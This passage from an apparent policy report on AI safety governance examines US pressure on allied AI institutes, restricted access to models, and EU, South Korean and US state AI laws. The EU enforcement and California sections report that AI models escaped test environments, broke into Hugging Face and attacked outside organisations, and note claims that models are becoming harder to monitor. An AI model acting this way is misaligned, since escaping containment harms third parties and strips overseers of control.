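A single divergence between two countries over less than two years also cannot establish a correlation, and Britain has not changed its governing party since the renaming. Its institute survived the switch from Conservative to Labour in 2024, but both parties wanted it, so it has yet to operate under a government that does not. The American body came under such a government in 2025 and kept its staff, tests and new agreements for another year before the worst losses came, so it may take more than a year after a hostile government arrives to know what has survived.

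The British government's institute provided some insurance. When Washington stopped publishing, the institute was still testing frontier models and publishing its findings. But this insurance is incomplete because the institute depends on American companies for access to their models.

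## How US policy reaches the AI rules and institutes of allied countries

The US government can weaken AI safety work in an allied country even if politics there stays the same. It can threaten tariffs, refuse entry to officials, press governments at summits, encourage parties that share its views, or stop American developers from sharing their models. If these methods work, a change in US policy affects its allies at the same time, and spreading institutions among them protects safety work less than it would if each country's policy depended only on its own elections.

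Most American pressure has concerned social media, online markets and digital taxes. *Trump II vs. Digital Governance* (Velliet 2026), a study for the French research institute IFRI, lists the EU's AI Act among Washington's targets. But more than 60% of the posts on X in which American officials criticised European regulation cited censorship or free speech. So the evidence on trade, visas, diplomacy and party networks comes mainly from related areas of policy rather than AI itself. Only the 2026 restrictions on models directly affected AI safety testing.

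### Trade terms and tariff threats

Tariffs give the United States leverage because they also hurt exporters outside the technology sector. The United States threatens tariffs on a country's goods, then offers relief if its government accepts limits on digital regulation. Those exporters then have a reason to lobby their own government against the rules.

CSIS's *The New Containment Doctrine* found clauses against digital regulation in trade agreements or frameworks with at least eight countries. Argentina, El Salvador, Guatemala, Malaysia, Indonesia and Cambodia signed binding versions, though none had entered into force when CSIS wrote. Ecuador and Thailand accepted similar wording in non-binding frameworks. The signatories promise to refrain from "measures that discriminate against U.S. digital services". Only Malaysia kept an explicit right to regulate in the public interest.

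The clauses cover digital rules in general and do not mention AI, but they are vague enough to cover a law that binds mostly American AI developers. They constrain binding rules more than institutes, because a testing team without legal powers imposes no requirements. None of the six signatories belonged to the original network of safety institutes, so the clauses mainly limit where new AI rules could appear later.

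For example, in late October 2025 the French parliament considered raising the tax on digital services, and American politicians threatened "aggressive retaliatory action". French wine and spirits producers feared tariffs and campaigned against the increase. They attached a letter from members of the US Congress to their own letter to the MP responsible. Radio France, whose investigation Velliet cites, concluded that American pressure had made France give up the increase.

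Larger markets have resisted US pressure better. Brazil's government sent its Congress a bill on competition in digital markets in September 2025. The United States opened an investigation into Brazilian trade practices, and a House committee complained in writing, but Brazil did not withdraw the bill. The EU promised in an August 2025 framework agreement with the United States to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", but the European Commission kept its two main digital laws out of the talks. That November, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said the EU would have to relax its digital rules to get lower tariffs on steel and aluminium.

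CSIS attributes the difference to market size and domestic support for the rules. A small economy can gain immediate relief for its farm goods by giving up rules it has not yet written. South Korea, a member of the institute network, falls between the two groups. It drafted its online platform bill narrowly, partly to avoid a confrontation, but the United States still raised the bill repeatedly in trade talks.

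The tariff threat has become less certain. The US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs President Trump had imposed under an emergency powers law, though he can still threaten new ones under other trade laws.

### Entry bans

On 23 December 2025 the State Department announced that it would bar five Europeans from the United States. The best known was Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner. The others represented non-profits that work against disinformation and online hate: Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index, and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg and Josephine Ballon of HateAid. Velliet gives the December date and the names, citing the department's announcement, but CSIS dates the bans to January 2026 and describes all five as officials who helped draft EU laws.

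The bans expose people who work on regulation to personal consequences. Secretary of State Marco Rubio had threatened them since May 2025, and once they were in place he said he was willing to expand the list "if others do not reverse course". In July 2025 and February 2026, Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee also published the names and email addresses of Commission staff who enforce digital rules.

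CSIS saw no sign that Brussels was retreating after the bans. That is only partial evidence that the bans failed, because a ban can also work by discouraging people from making proposals in the first place. None of the five people banned was an AI evaluator, but four worked for non-profits, so independence from government does not protect against this kind of pressure. A ban would also hurt evaluators who have to visit developers in California more than it hurts a retired commissioner.

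### Diplomacy

At the Paris AI summit on 11 February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation" could "kill a transformative industry" and called Europe's rules a mistake for both Europeans and Americans. France, India, China and many other countries still signed the summit statement, which the United States and Britain refused to sign.

The pressure continued in August 2025, when the State Department told its embassies in Europe to object to the Digital Services Act, the EU law on illegal content on online platforms, and to propose amendments. Some officials also linked the issue to defence. As a candidate in 2024, Vance said that American support for NATO should depend on the alliance's attitude to free speech. Christopher Landau of the State Department made a similar link in December 2025, after the EU fined X €120 million. A European diplomat told Velliet that these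 methods were effective because they were combined and because of "their unpredictability".

US influence is harder to judge in the G7 leaders' June 2025 statement, "AI for Prosperity". It dealt mainly with energy and with adoption by businesses and governments, and contained little about the risks of advanced models. That suited the US government, but Canada chaired the summit and had its own reasons to promote adoption. The text alone does not show whether the other six governments gave way to the United States or already agreed with it.

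Diplomacy has failed in other cases. In 2025 the institute network rejected a new name proposed by the United States and Britain. By November 2026 Britain had moved away from Washington's position. In the session that Byrne transcribed, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for developers to report incidents quickly and for independent experts to check how they manage risks, possibly from inside the companies. By contrast, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that Trump thinks American developers should largely police themselves.

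### Political networks and lobbying

One aim of the US National Security Strategy of December 2025 is "cultivating resistance to Europe's current trajectory within European nations". Unlike foreign officials, domestic opponents of regulation can vote and campaign, so the US government gains by giving them attention, arguments and money.

Velliet documents contacts between US officials and European politicians. Vance met leaders of the AfD, Germany's main far-right party, in February 2025. The American ambassador to the EU discussed simpler regulation with Nicola Procaccini, a member of the European Parliament from Italy's governing party. The State Department also plans to fund European think tanks that share the administration's views on free speech. But the group of vocal politicians is small, and four accounts produced more than a third of the X posts by European elected officials that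 Velliet counted.

Large platforms have raised their EU lobbying spending by 33.6% since 2023, and in the first half of 2025 they met Commission representatives more than once a day on average. Velliet thinks American opposition also influenced a cybersecurity proposal in January 2026. The Commission left out a safeguard France had wanted against foreign laws that could reach data held in European clouds.

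The network lost its most important government in 2026, when Hungarians voted out Viktor Orbán. A year earlier, a senior State Department official had told Hungary's culture minister that the two countries were "united in our defense of free speech". Elections can therefore remove a channel of American influence as well as create one. Elections affect corporate lobbying less, because companies can lobby whoever wins.

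### Control over the models

Washington can restrict access to American models without an ally's agreement by acting directly on the developers. It can issue a legal order, such as an export control, or make a request that companies find hard to refuse.

In April 2026 the British institute published the results of its tests on a preview of Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. The preview was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a computer network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. In June the US government placed export restrictions on two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which cut off foreign users. Anthropic withdrew the models, Gold reported for CNN in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*.

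Later that month two White House offices asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners, and OpenAI agreed. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

The US government lifted the export restrictions around the start of July, but the Commerce Department can reimpose them, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*. The government also began approving the lists of partners that received the most capable models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The White House called this arrangement voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*.

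On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without letting the British institute test it first. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the Financial Times called this a first for a major model. Anthropic gave no public reason at the time, and comparable American organisations did get access. But the institute was able to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release in the same period, so it looked as if the decision might have been Anthropic's own.

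On 24 September, Politico reported a different explanation, that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until the US government had tested them. Its sources were a senior administration official and another person familiar with the matter, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The American official said that the aim was to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies".

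The White House had a reasonable security argument. A model that can break into networks is dangerous to anyone who has not yet fixed the weaknesses it can find, and each extra tester is another place it could leak from. The request was also for a delay, so the institute may have been able to test GPT-6 Astra because the American review of that model had already finished.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in the Straits Times, interpreted the reversal as a sign of a softer American attitude to international safety work. Butcher adds that Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, had lobbied privately, and that the institute regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

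*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper reports. The real interruption was longer. Mythos 5.1 had been out for 40 days when the Telegraph published its story.

The institute has had substantial access since then. On 1 December it published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which describes tests of OpenAI's models with their cyber safeguards switched off. Outsiders normally need the developer's help to test models this way. The paper does not show whether the institute received GPT-6.2 Astra before its release.

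Observers disagree about how much the episode matters. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, expects similar episodes because the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. McBride called any British strategy that relies on the institute beyond the next two years "unserious". Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, called the episode a "worrying precedent" and pointed out that the British institute has more capacity than its American counterpart. That capacity may have helped Britain, because the US government and the developers would lose useful test results if the ban continued.

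Unlike most of the changes in 2025, this restriction came from a government that was becoming more worried about AI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the new testing agreements that American officials announced in May 2026 a sharp change from rapid innovation without guardrails. A government that takes dangerous models more seriously may also restrict access to them more tightly. Allied institutes could then lose theirs just as American testing expands, and the public would also be worse off if the US kept its results secret.

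The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also had to wait. It began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks, but it did not have Mythos 5.1. The US could also apply pressure through computing power. Trump has threatened to restrict exports of advanced chips to countries that tax or regulate American technology companies, and his administration considered requiring permits for AI chip sales worldwide before apparently shelving the plan in March 2026.

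### Four institutes and one permission

Suppose four institutes in different countries each have a 20% chance of failing for domestic reasons, and that these failures are independent. The chance that all four fail is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. Now suppose that they also need permission from one foreign government to test models, and that this permission has its own 20% chance of failing. All four stop if the permission fails, or if it holds and each institute fails separately:

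0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2⁴ = 0.2013, or 20.1%

The chance of total failure rises about 125-fold, while the risk for each institute rises from 20% to 36%. Earlier examples with a common shock kept each country's total risk at 20%, but here the permission adds a new risk.

| Arrangement | Risk for each institute | Chance that all four fail |
|---|---|---|
| No shared permission | 20% | 0.16% |
| All four need one permission | 36% | 20.1% |
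| The same, with domestic risks halved to 10% | 28% | 20.0% |
| The same, with the permission risk halved to 10% | 28% | 10.1% |
| One of the four needs no permission | 36% for three, 20% for one | 4.1% |

Halving the domestic risks helps any single institute as much as halving the permission risk, but only halving the permission risk substantially reduces the chance that all the institutes fail. If one institute no longer needs the permission, that chance falls by about four-fifths.

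The 20% figures are illustrative, and the interruption in 2026 was milder than the failure in this example. The British institute kept its staff, tools and budget, so it could resume testing as soon as the White House relented. A temporary failure can still do harm if a developer releases a dangerous model in the meantime, because only tests done before release can influence whether and how the model is released.

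Institutes can reduce their dependence on this permission in several ways, each with limits:

- **Testing models with public weights.** Anyone can download and test these, but an institute that tested nothing else would miss the leading American models.
- **A legal right to access.** Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argues that an institute that relies on volunteers "has no teeth", and wants governments to make independent testing mandatory. But a developer could then face a foreign law that requires access and an American order that forbids it. It might respond by withdrawing the model from that country.
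- **Work that needs no early access.** Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the British institute to support the companies that test AI systems commercially, and to do more research on ways of verifying what AI systems and agents do. Its open-source testing software, Inspect, is already in use at several other national institutes, which can keep using it whatever Washington decides.
- **A domestic developer.** An institute can test models from a company in its own country without American permission. The same company gives its government a reason to resist regulation, as Mistral did in France.

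### Whether foreign rules discriminate against American companies

Many Americans think European digital rules unfairly single out American companies. In February 2026, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an industry-friendly Washington think tank, made this case against the Digital Services Act in *Europe's DSA Puts an Unfair Target on American Tech Companies*, an article Velliet cites.

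Much of the argument concerns size thresholds. The Digital Services Act puts extra duties on platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU. France's digital tax applies to companies with global revenue above €750 million and French revenue above €25 million. Most of the companies above these thresholds are American. They have to pay for compliance, and rules on data and competition can also disrupt how they make money. US complaints about such rules are older than the Trump administration. In 2015 President Obama described Europe's response to Google and Facebook as "sometimes a mask for European protectionism", and the Biden administration also tried to weaken European digital rules.

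Velliet replies that the thresholds are based on companies' size and influence, and that American companies cross them because they dominate the market. The Digital Services Act also applies only to services offered to users in the EU. This reply works less well for the proposed cloud rules, which would have required immunity from foreign laws and so would have excluded American suppliers because of where they are based.

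The disagreement is partly about whether to judge a rule discriminatory by its criteria or by its effects. The trade agreements bar digital taxes that discriminate against American companies "in law or in fact", which includes effects. By that standard, any strict rule for developers of the most powerful AI models would be discriminatory while most of those developers are American. Careful drafting would not solve this, as South Korea found with its platform bill. A government that wants binding AI rules has to expect to be accused of discrimination and decide whether it can accept the consequences.

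In July 2026, the European Commission was trying to get access to Mythos, and a delegation was in the United States to plan a dialogue on technology. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters that "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation". This position protects the EU only partly, because the Commission can refuse to change a law in return for access but cannot make Washington grant that access.

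### American pressure or a shared mood

Allied governments may retreat from AI safety because Washington pushes them to, or because they share its worries about growth and competition. European doubts began before Trump returned to office. France, Germany and Italy opposed EU rules in 2023, and a September 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, argued that heavy regulation, including the EU's data and AI laws, was holding back European technology companies. American pressure in 2025 therefore cannot be the only reason the EU later postponed parts of the AI Act.

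It is less clear whether US policy influenced Britain's decision to rename its institute. Britain made the change before the United States renamed its own, so it cannot have been copying the American name. But the change came in the same week as Vance's speech in Paris, and Britain may have been adapting to what it expected the United States to want.

Several kinds of evidence would help to separate the two explanations.

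| Evidence | If American pressure is the cause | If a shared mood is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Allies change course after American demands | Allies change course before the demands, or without any |
| Countries that change most | Those most dependent on American trade, defence or models | Those with slow growth or AI companies to promote |
| When American policy reverses | Allies reverse soon afterwards | Allies continue until their own reasons change |
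| Government papers and letters | Mention tariffs, visas or access to models | Mention growth, productivity or domestic companies |
| Similarity between two allies | Less similar to each other than to the United States | As similar to each other as to the United States |

The last row follows from a simple model. If US policy affects two allies separately and nothing else links them, the correlation between their losses is the product of each ally's correlation with American losses. If each has a correlation of 0.5 with the United States, the correlation between them is 0.25. If a shared mood instead affected all three countries alike, every pair would have a correlation of 0.5. Four allied hosts would be equivalent to 2.3 independent countries in the first case and 1.6 in the second. There are far too few observations to estimate these correlations for AI safety bodies, and allies copying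 one another would make the two cases harder to tell apart.

The written evidence is better for individual cases. The French producers' letter and the White House's request to developers both show American pressure. Draghi's report and the French position in 2023 show a mood that arose in Europe. No comparable document establishes whether American pressure led to the renaming of Britain's AI Safety Institute or to the G7 statement.

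Policy in Britain and the United States moved back towards safety in 2026. Here again, Britain may have followed Washington, or both governments may have responded to the same outside influence. Burnham spoke of "guardrails, to use President Trump's phrase", but he also told MPs that his position came partly from conversations with the leading developers, some of whom worried that AI was advancing too fast and thought governments needed to act. The same few companies talk to every government, so they can influence several at once without any instruction from Washington.

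If allied governments change their AI policies together mainly because of American pressure, the safest hosts for safety institutes are the countries that depend least on the United States for trade and defence. If the main cause is a shared political mood, that independence matters less, and it is better to choose countries with different economic interests in AI.

If a future American president dropped the tariff threats, it would become clearer why European governments had weakened their rules. If they then revived those rules, that would suggest US pressure had been deterring them. Otherwise, their own doubts were probably the main reason.

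## Binding AI safety rules that survived or were added after 2025

A binding rule is a legal duty on AI developers backed by penalties. Binding rules on severe AI risk became more common in 2025 and 2026, while the US government pressed its allies to loosen digital regulation. South Korea's AI law took effect in January 2026, and the EU gained the power to enforce its duties on the most capable models that August. California, New York and Illinois also passed laws. A government that loses interest in AI safety can neglect such a law, but it usually cannot repeal it alone.

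### Why a law is harder to undo than a programme

One person can end an executive programme. In October 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct private industry, to order companies that trained very powerful models to report their plans and safety test results to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which ended the duty without a vote in Congress. The Commerce Department had proposed a regulation to make the reports routine but never finished it. A finished regulation would probably have lasted longer, because an agency normally has to publish its plan to repeal one and consider public comments.

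A new national government hostile to the EU's AI Act could not amend or repeal it alone. The European Commission has to propose any change, and both the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the 27 national governments, have to approve it. Approval in the Council takes at least 15 countries that together have at least 65% of the EU's population.

Suppose that each body whose consent is needed to scrap a rule has a 50% chance of wanting to do so during a political cycle. If one body can scrap the rule alone, the risk is 50%. If three independent bodies must agree, it is 12.5%. If the three share a political climate and their views have a correlation of 0.5, it is 31% (using the beta model from the earlier examples). A shared political climate therefore weakens the protection within one legal system, as it does across countries.

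The obstacles that make a law hard to repeal also make new laws hard to pass, and Congress has still not replaced Biden's order with a statute. A law can weaken even if its text stays the same, because the executive decides how many experts to hire and which cases to bring.

### The EU's duties on general-purpose models

General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, can do many different tasks. The AI Act requires every company that offers one in the EU, wherever the company is based, to document the model, have a copyright policy and summarise the training data.

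The Act places heavier duties on developers of models that pose "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations does so. These developers must test their models, assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and protect the models against theft.

These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself and order a developer to reduce a risk. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of global annual revenue, whichever is higher, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face New EU AI Crackdown as Regulators Gain Enforcement Power* (2026). The office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers if those fail, according to the law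 firm publication WSGR Data Advisor (2026).

The office first used its powers in late August, when it sent questions about cybersecurity, safety and copyright to more than 30 providers, according to Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. By then, two incidents had made safety and security urgent concerns. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman warned that Brussels could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

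In October the AI Office sent separate requests to OpenAI and Anthropic because it considered their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews story. By late November the Commission was asking for more information. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment and security. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

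Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had until then "only sent requests for information" (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The cases may depend on the Act's exemption for research, since both incidents happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources thought that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks, but legal experts doubted in October that the Act extends that far. If the experts are right, the law has a serious gap, because a model can escape its developer's control before anyone offers it for sale.

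### The 2026 amendment

The Commission proposed its first substantial changes to the Act in November 2025. After months of deadlock, negotiators reached a deal in May 2026, and Regulation 2026/1744, usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July.

The amendment mainly postponed the duties on "high-risk" AI systems, a category that depends on how people use a system. The category includes tools that sort job applications, decide on loans, mark exams or keep critical infrastructure safe. For most of these, the start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, it moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

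The official reason was partly practical. Companies can show that they comply by following technical standards, and Europe's standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, according to the European Parliament research service's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). There are no such standards for the duties on general-purpose models, and the Commission had not yet requested any. It points developers to a voluntary Code of Practice, but following the code does not give them the legal presumption of compliance that following standards does.

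The amendment kept the original schedule for the duties on general-purpose models and for the start of the AI Office's powers over those models, as Tech Jacks Solutions pointed out after the May deal. It also added a ban, from December 2026, on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent or images of child abuse, and gave the AI Office some new enforcement powers.

National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies against treating the amendment as a broad pause. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), Raposo calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that they only gave the EU more time, because the requirements for high-risk systems remain excessive. If Raposo is right, pressure to weaken those requirements will return before they take effect.

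### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act applies to domestic and foreign companies that develop or offer AI in the country, and large foreign companies must appoint a local representative. Its safety duties cover models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers of these models must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, and set up a system for monitoring and responding to accidents.

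The maximum fine is only 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and when the law took effect on 22 January 2026, the government promised not to fine anyone for at least a year. The duties are legally binding, but so far they have worked more like official guidance.

South Korea's National Assembly passed the law almost unanimously on 26 December 2024, twelve days after impeaching President Yoon Suk Yeol for declaring martial law. The opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, won the presidency the following June, and the law still took effect on schedule. But Lee's party already held a majority in the assembly that passed it, so the country has not yet had a government that wanted to repeal the law.

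Japan also passed an AI law in 2025, but it has no penalties and so contains no binding rules in this sense.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report on each new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

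This approach lets companies design their own precautions and relies on the government to check them. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) support it in *Trust but Verify*, arguing that nobody yet knows enough about the risks to write detailed rules and that the reports will provide evidence for later ones. They also think California needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate models and make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

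The Hugging Face break-in exposed that second weakness within seven months. The state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Most of the law's definitions of a critical incident require a death, an injury or a catastrophic risk that has materialised. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, first proposed a broader bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 53 also lost provisions on safety and liability after industry lobbying (Winshell, 2025, *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*).

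A watchdog group alleged in February that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied. No penalty seems to have followed.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, used older law to sue OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face incident. He accused the company of deceiving the public about safety and creating a "public nuisance", a legal term for conduct that endangers a community. He wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices in question (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has found. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (CyberScoop, 2026) reports that the complaint also accuses the company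 of answering subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted documents. If so, even a state that can issue subpoenas can struggle to find out what happened inside a developer.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It places similar duties on companies of the same size, but with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature had approved fines of up to $10 million and $30 million, and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Hochul negotiated lower fines and the removal of the ban.

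Illinois has since passed a similar law covering transparency, safety plans and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

California's rules are harder for several leading developers to avoid than foreign ones, because companies headquartered in the state cannot escape them simply by keeping a product out of the local market. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI even asked the state to add requirements to SB 53 after the summer's incidents. Support from companies makes repeal less likely, though a large company can also gain from rules that its smaller rivals find expensive.

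### Federal attempts to override state laws

State laws offer some protection against changes in federal policy. When the federal government dropped its own safety requirements in 2025, California passed new ones within nine months. But under the US Constitution a valid federal law overrides conflicting state laws, so Congress could cancel all the states' rules at once. Republicans and the Trump administration have tried several ways to override them.

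| Date | Attempt | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, in a budget bill | Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| November 2025 | Similar language for the annual defence bill | Congress left it out |
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365, creating a Justice Department task force to sue states and withholding some broadband funds | No court ruling on a state AI law by late November 2026 |
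| March 2026 | White House proposal for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | Congress has not passed it |
| June 2026 | House draft freezing state laws on AI development for three years, with audits of leading developers twice a year | House Democrats rejected it within hours |
| July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission draft statement that federal rules override laws like Colorado's | Still a proposal in late November |

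None of these is a statute, and Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, argues that neither the president nor an agency can abolish state laws without one (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

Opposition to an override comes from both parties. A bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general, including California's Bonta, opposed the defence bill language (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025). In August 2026 Iowa's Republican attorney general led 15 states in demanding answers from OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in. State action on AI therefore depends less on which party is in power than federal policy has since 2025.

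Federal pressure can weaken state AI rules even without a federal statute. Colorado passed a law in 2024 to prevent discrimination by AI in decisions about jobs, housing and other services. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI challenged it in court, and in May 2026, before any judge had ruled, the state replaced it with a law that relies mostly on notices to consumers. EPIC said the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits were not the only cause. The governor had doubts when he signed the original law, and the legislature had already postponed it in 2025.

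The main bill now is the FRONTIER Act, by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. Its original text would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. The California, New York and Illinois laws cover almost exactly these subjects, although the word "new" might exempt laws already in force. The bill would preserve generally applicable law, so suits like Bonta's could probably continue.

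Trahan proposed a different approach, "floor preemption", on 19 November. A federal law would replace weaker state laws and leave more protective ones in place. This would add a layer of protection, because the stronger state laws would remain if the federal law were repealed. Someone would still have to decide which state laws are more protective.

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but Trump can veto their bills. A sweeping override and a strict federal law that the president opposes both look unlikely before 2029.

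A federal override could void the same law in every state at once, so passing it in more states would not reduce that risk. This limits how much protection several states can offer. A law in another country would not be exposed to that override.

### Whether the duties on the most capable models were steadier

| Rule | Main subject | Change since January 2025 | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
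| US executive order of 2023 | Most capable models | Revoked | No replacement statute |
| EU duties on general-purpose models | Most capable models, with lighter duties on others | Kept | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU duties on high-risk systems | Uses such as hiring and credit | Delayed by 12 to 16 months | Start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU ban on AI-generated sexual abuse images | Harmful uses | Added | Applies from December 2026 |
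| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Most capable models, some sensitive uses | Kept, with fines delayed | In force since January 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Most capable models | Added | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Most capable models | Added, after weakening | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois law | Most capable models | Added | Passed |
| Colorado's AI Act | Discrimination in important decisions | Delayed, then weakened | Rewritten in May 2026 |

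In laws passed by legislatures, duties on the most capable models have been more stable than other AI duties. The EU kept them while postponing its high-risk duties, and three American states added them while Colorado cut back a law on everyday uses. But the revoked order also covered the most capable models, so its legal form seems to have mattered more than its subject.

The surviving rules may also have lasted because they are less demanding. They cover a handful of rich companies, and the American ones mostly require those companies to publish plans and report accidents. Rules on high-risk uses of AI affect thousands of banks, employers and manufacturers, all of which can lobby against them. Legislators also removed many of the stricter duties on advanced models before passing the laws. The record looks less steady if the vetoed SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act count as losses.

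Timing may also explain the EU outcome. When the Commission proposed the amendment, the duties on general-purpose models already applied, but the high-risk duties did not. Politicians find it easier to postpone a future rule than to suspend one that companies already follow. New York's law, which has not taken effect yet, may therefore be more vulnerable than California's.

### What these laws cannot replace

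A legal duty has little effect if nobody can check whether companies fulfil it. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the think tank Pour Demain found the AI Office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Pour Demain and other groups later warned European leaders in an open letter, summarised by Uuk, that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. A law therefore protects against losing legal powers much better than it protects against losing evaluators.

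EU law gives evaluators a right to demand access to models, which the British institute lacks. In the spring of 2026, when the Commission wanted to examine Anthropic's Mythos, a spokesman said it would secure access "if needed" once its powers began in August, according to IAPP. The AI Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, told members of the European Parliament that Anthropic would have to accept her office's jurisdiction to operate in the EU. But the right is limited because a developer can refuse to offer a model in Europe. Meta withheld some models in 2024, blaming uncertainty about European rules, and US export restrictions can force other companies to withhold theirs.

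Europeans might avoid some harm if a company withholds a dangerous model from them, but an accident elsewhere could still hurt them, and their regulator would have less information about the model. South Korea's market is smaller than the EU's, so a developer would lose less by leaving it.

The overlap between the laws still provides some insurance. Brussels and California are both pursuing OpenAI over the same break-in, under separate laws and with separate staff, so either could continue if the other dropped its case. Each could also use the other's findings, if confidentiality rules allow them to share evidence.

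Even if a delayed rule eventually takes effect, a 16-month postponement removes a third of its value over a four-year political cycle, assuming it would give equal protection every month. Most of the delayed EU duties concern unfair treatment more than catastrophe, but they also cover AI that keeps transport and other critical infrastructure safe. Europe's standards bodies were still working on nearly all the technical standards in October 2026, so the Commission may face the same argument for postponement in 2027.

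## The cost of running several small evaluation bodies instead of one large one

Regulators can enforce duties on AI developers only if someone can test the models, and testing teams are expensive to duplicate. Each evaluation body has fixed costs, so the same budget buys less testing when it is split among several bodies. The minimum efficient scale is the smallest size at which a body can do its work without a large cost or quality penalty. A smaller body may still write useful guidance, but it could not take over from a larger one that had closed.

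### What a body pays for before it tests anything

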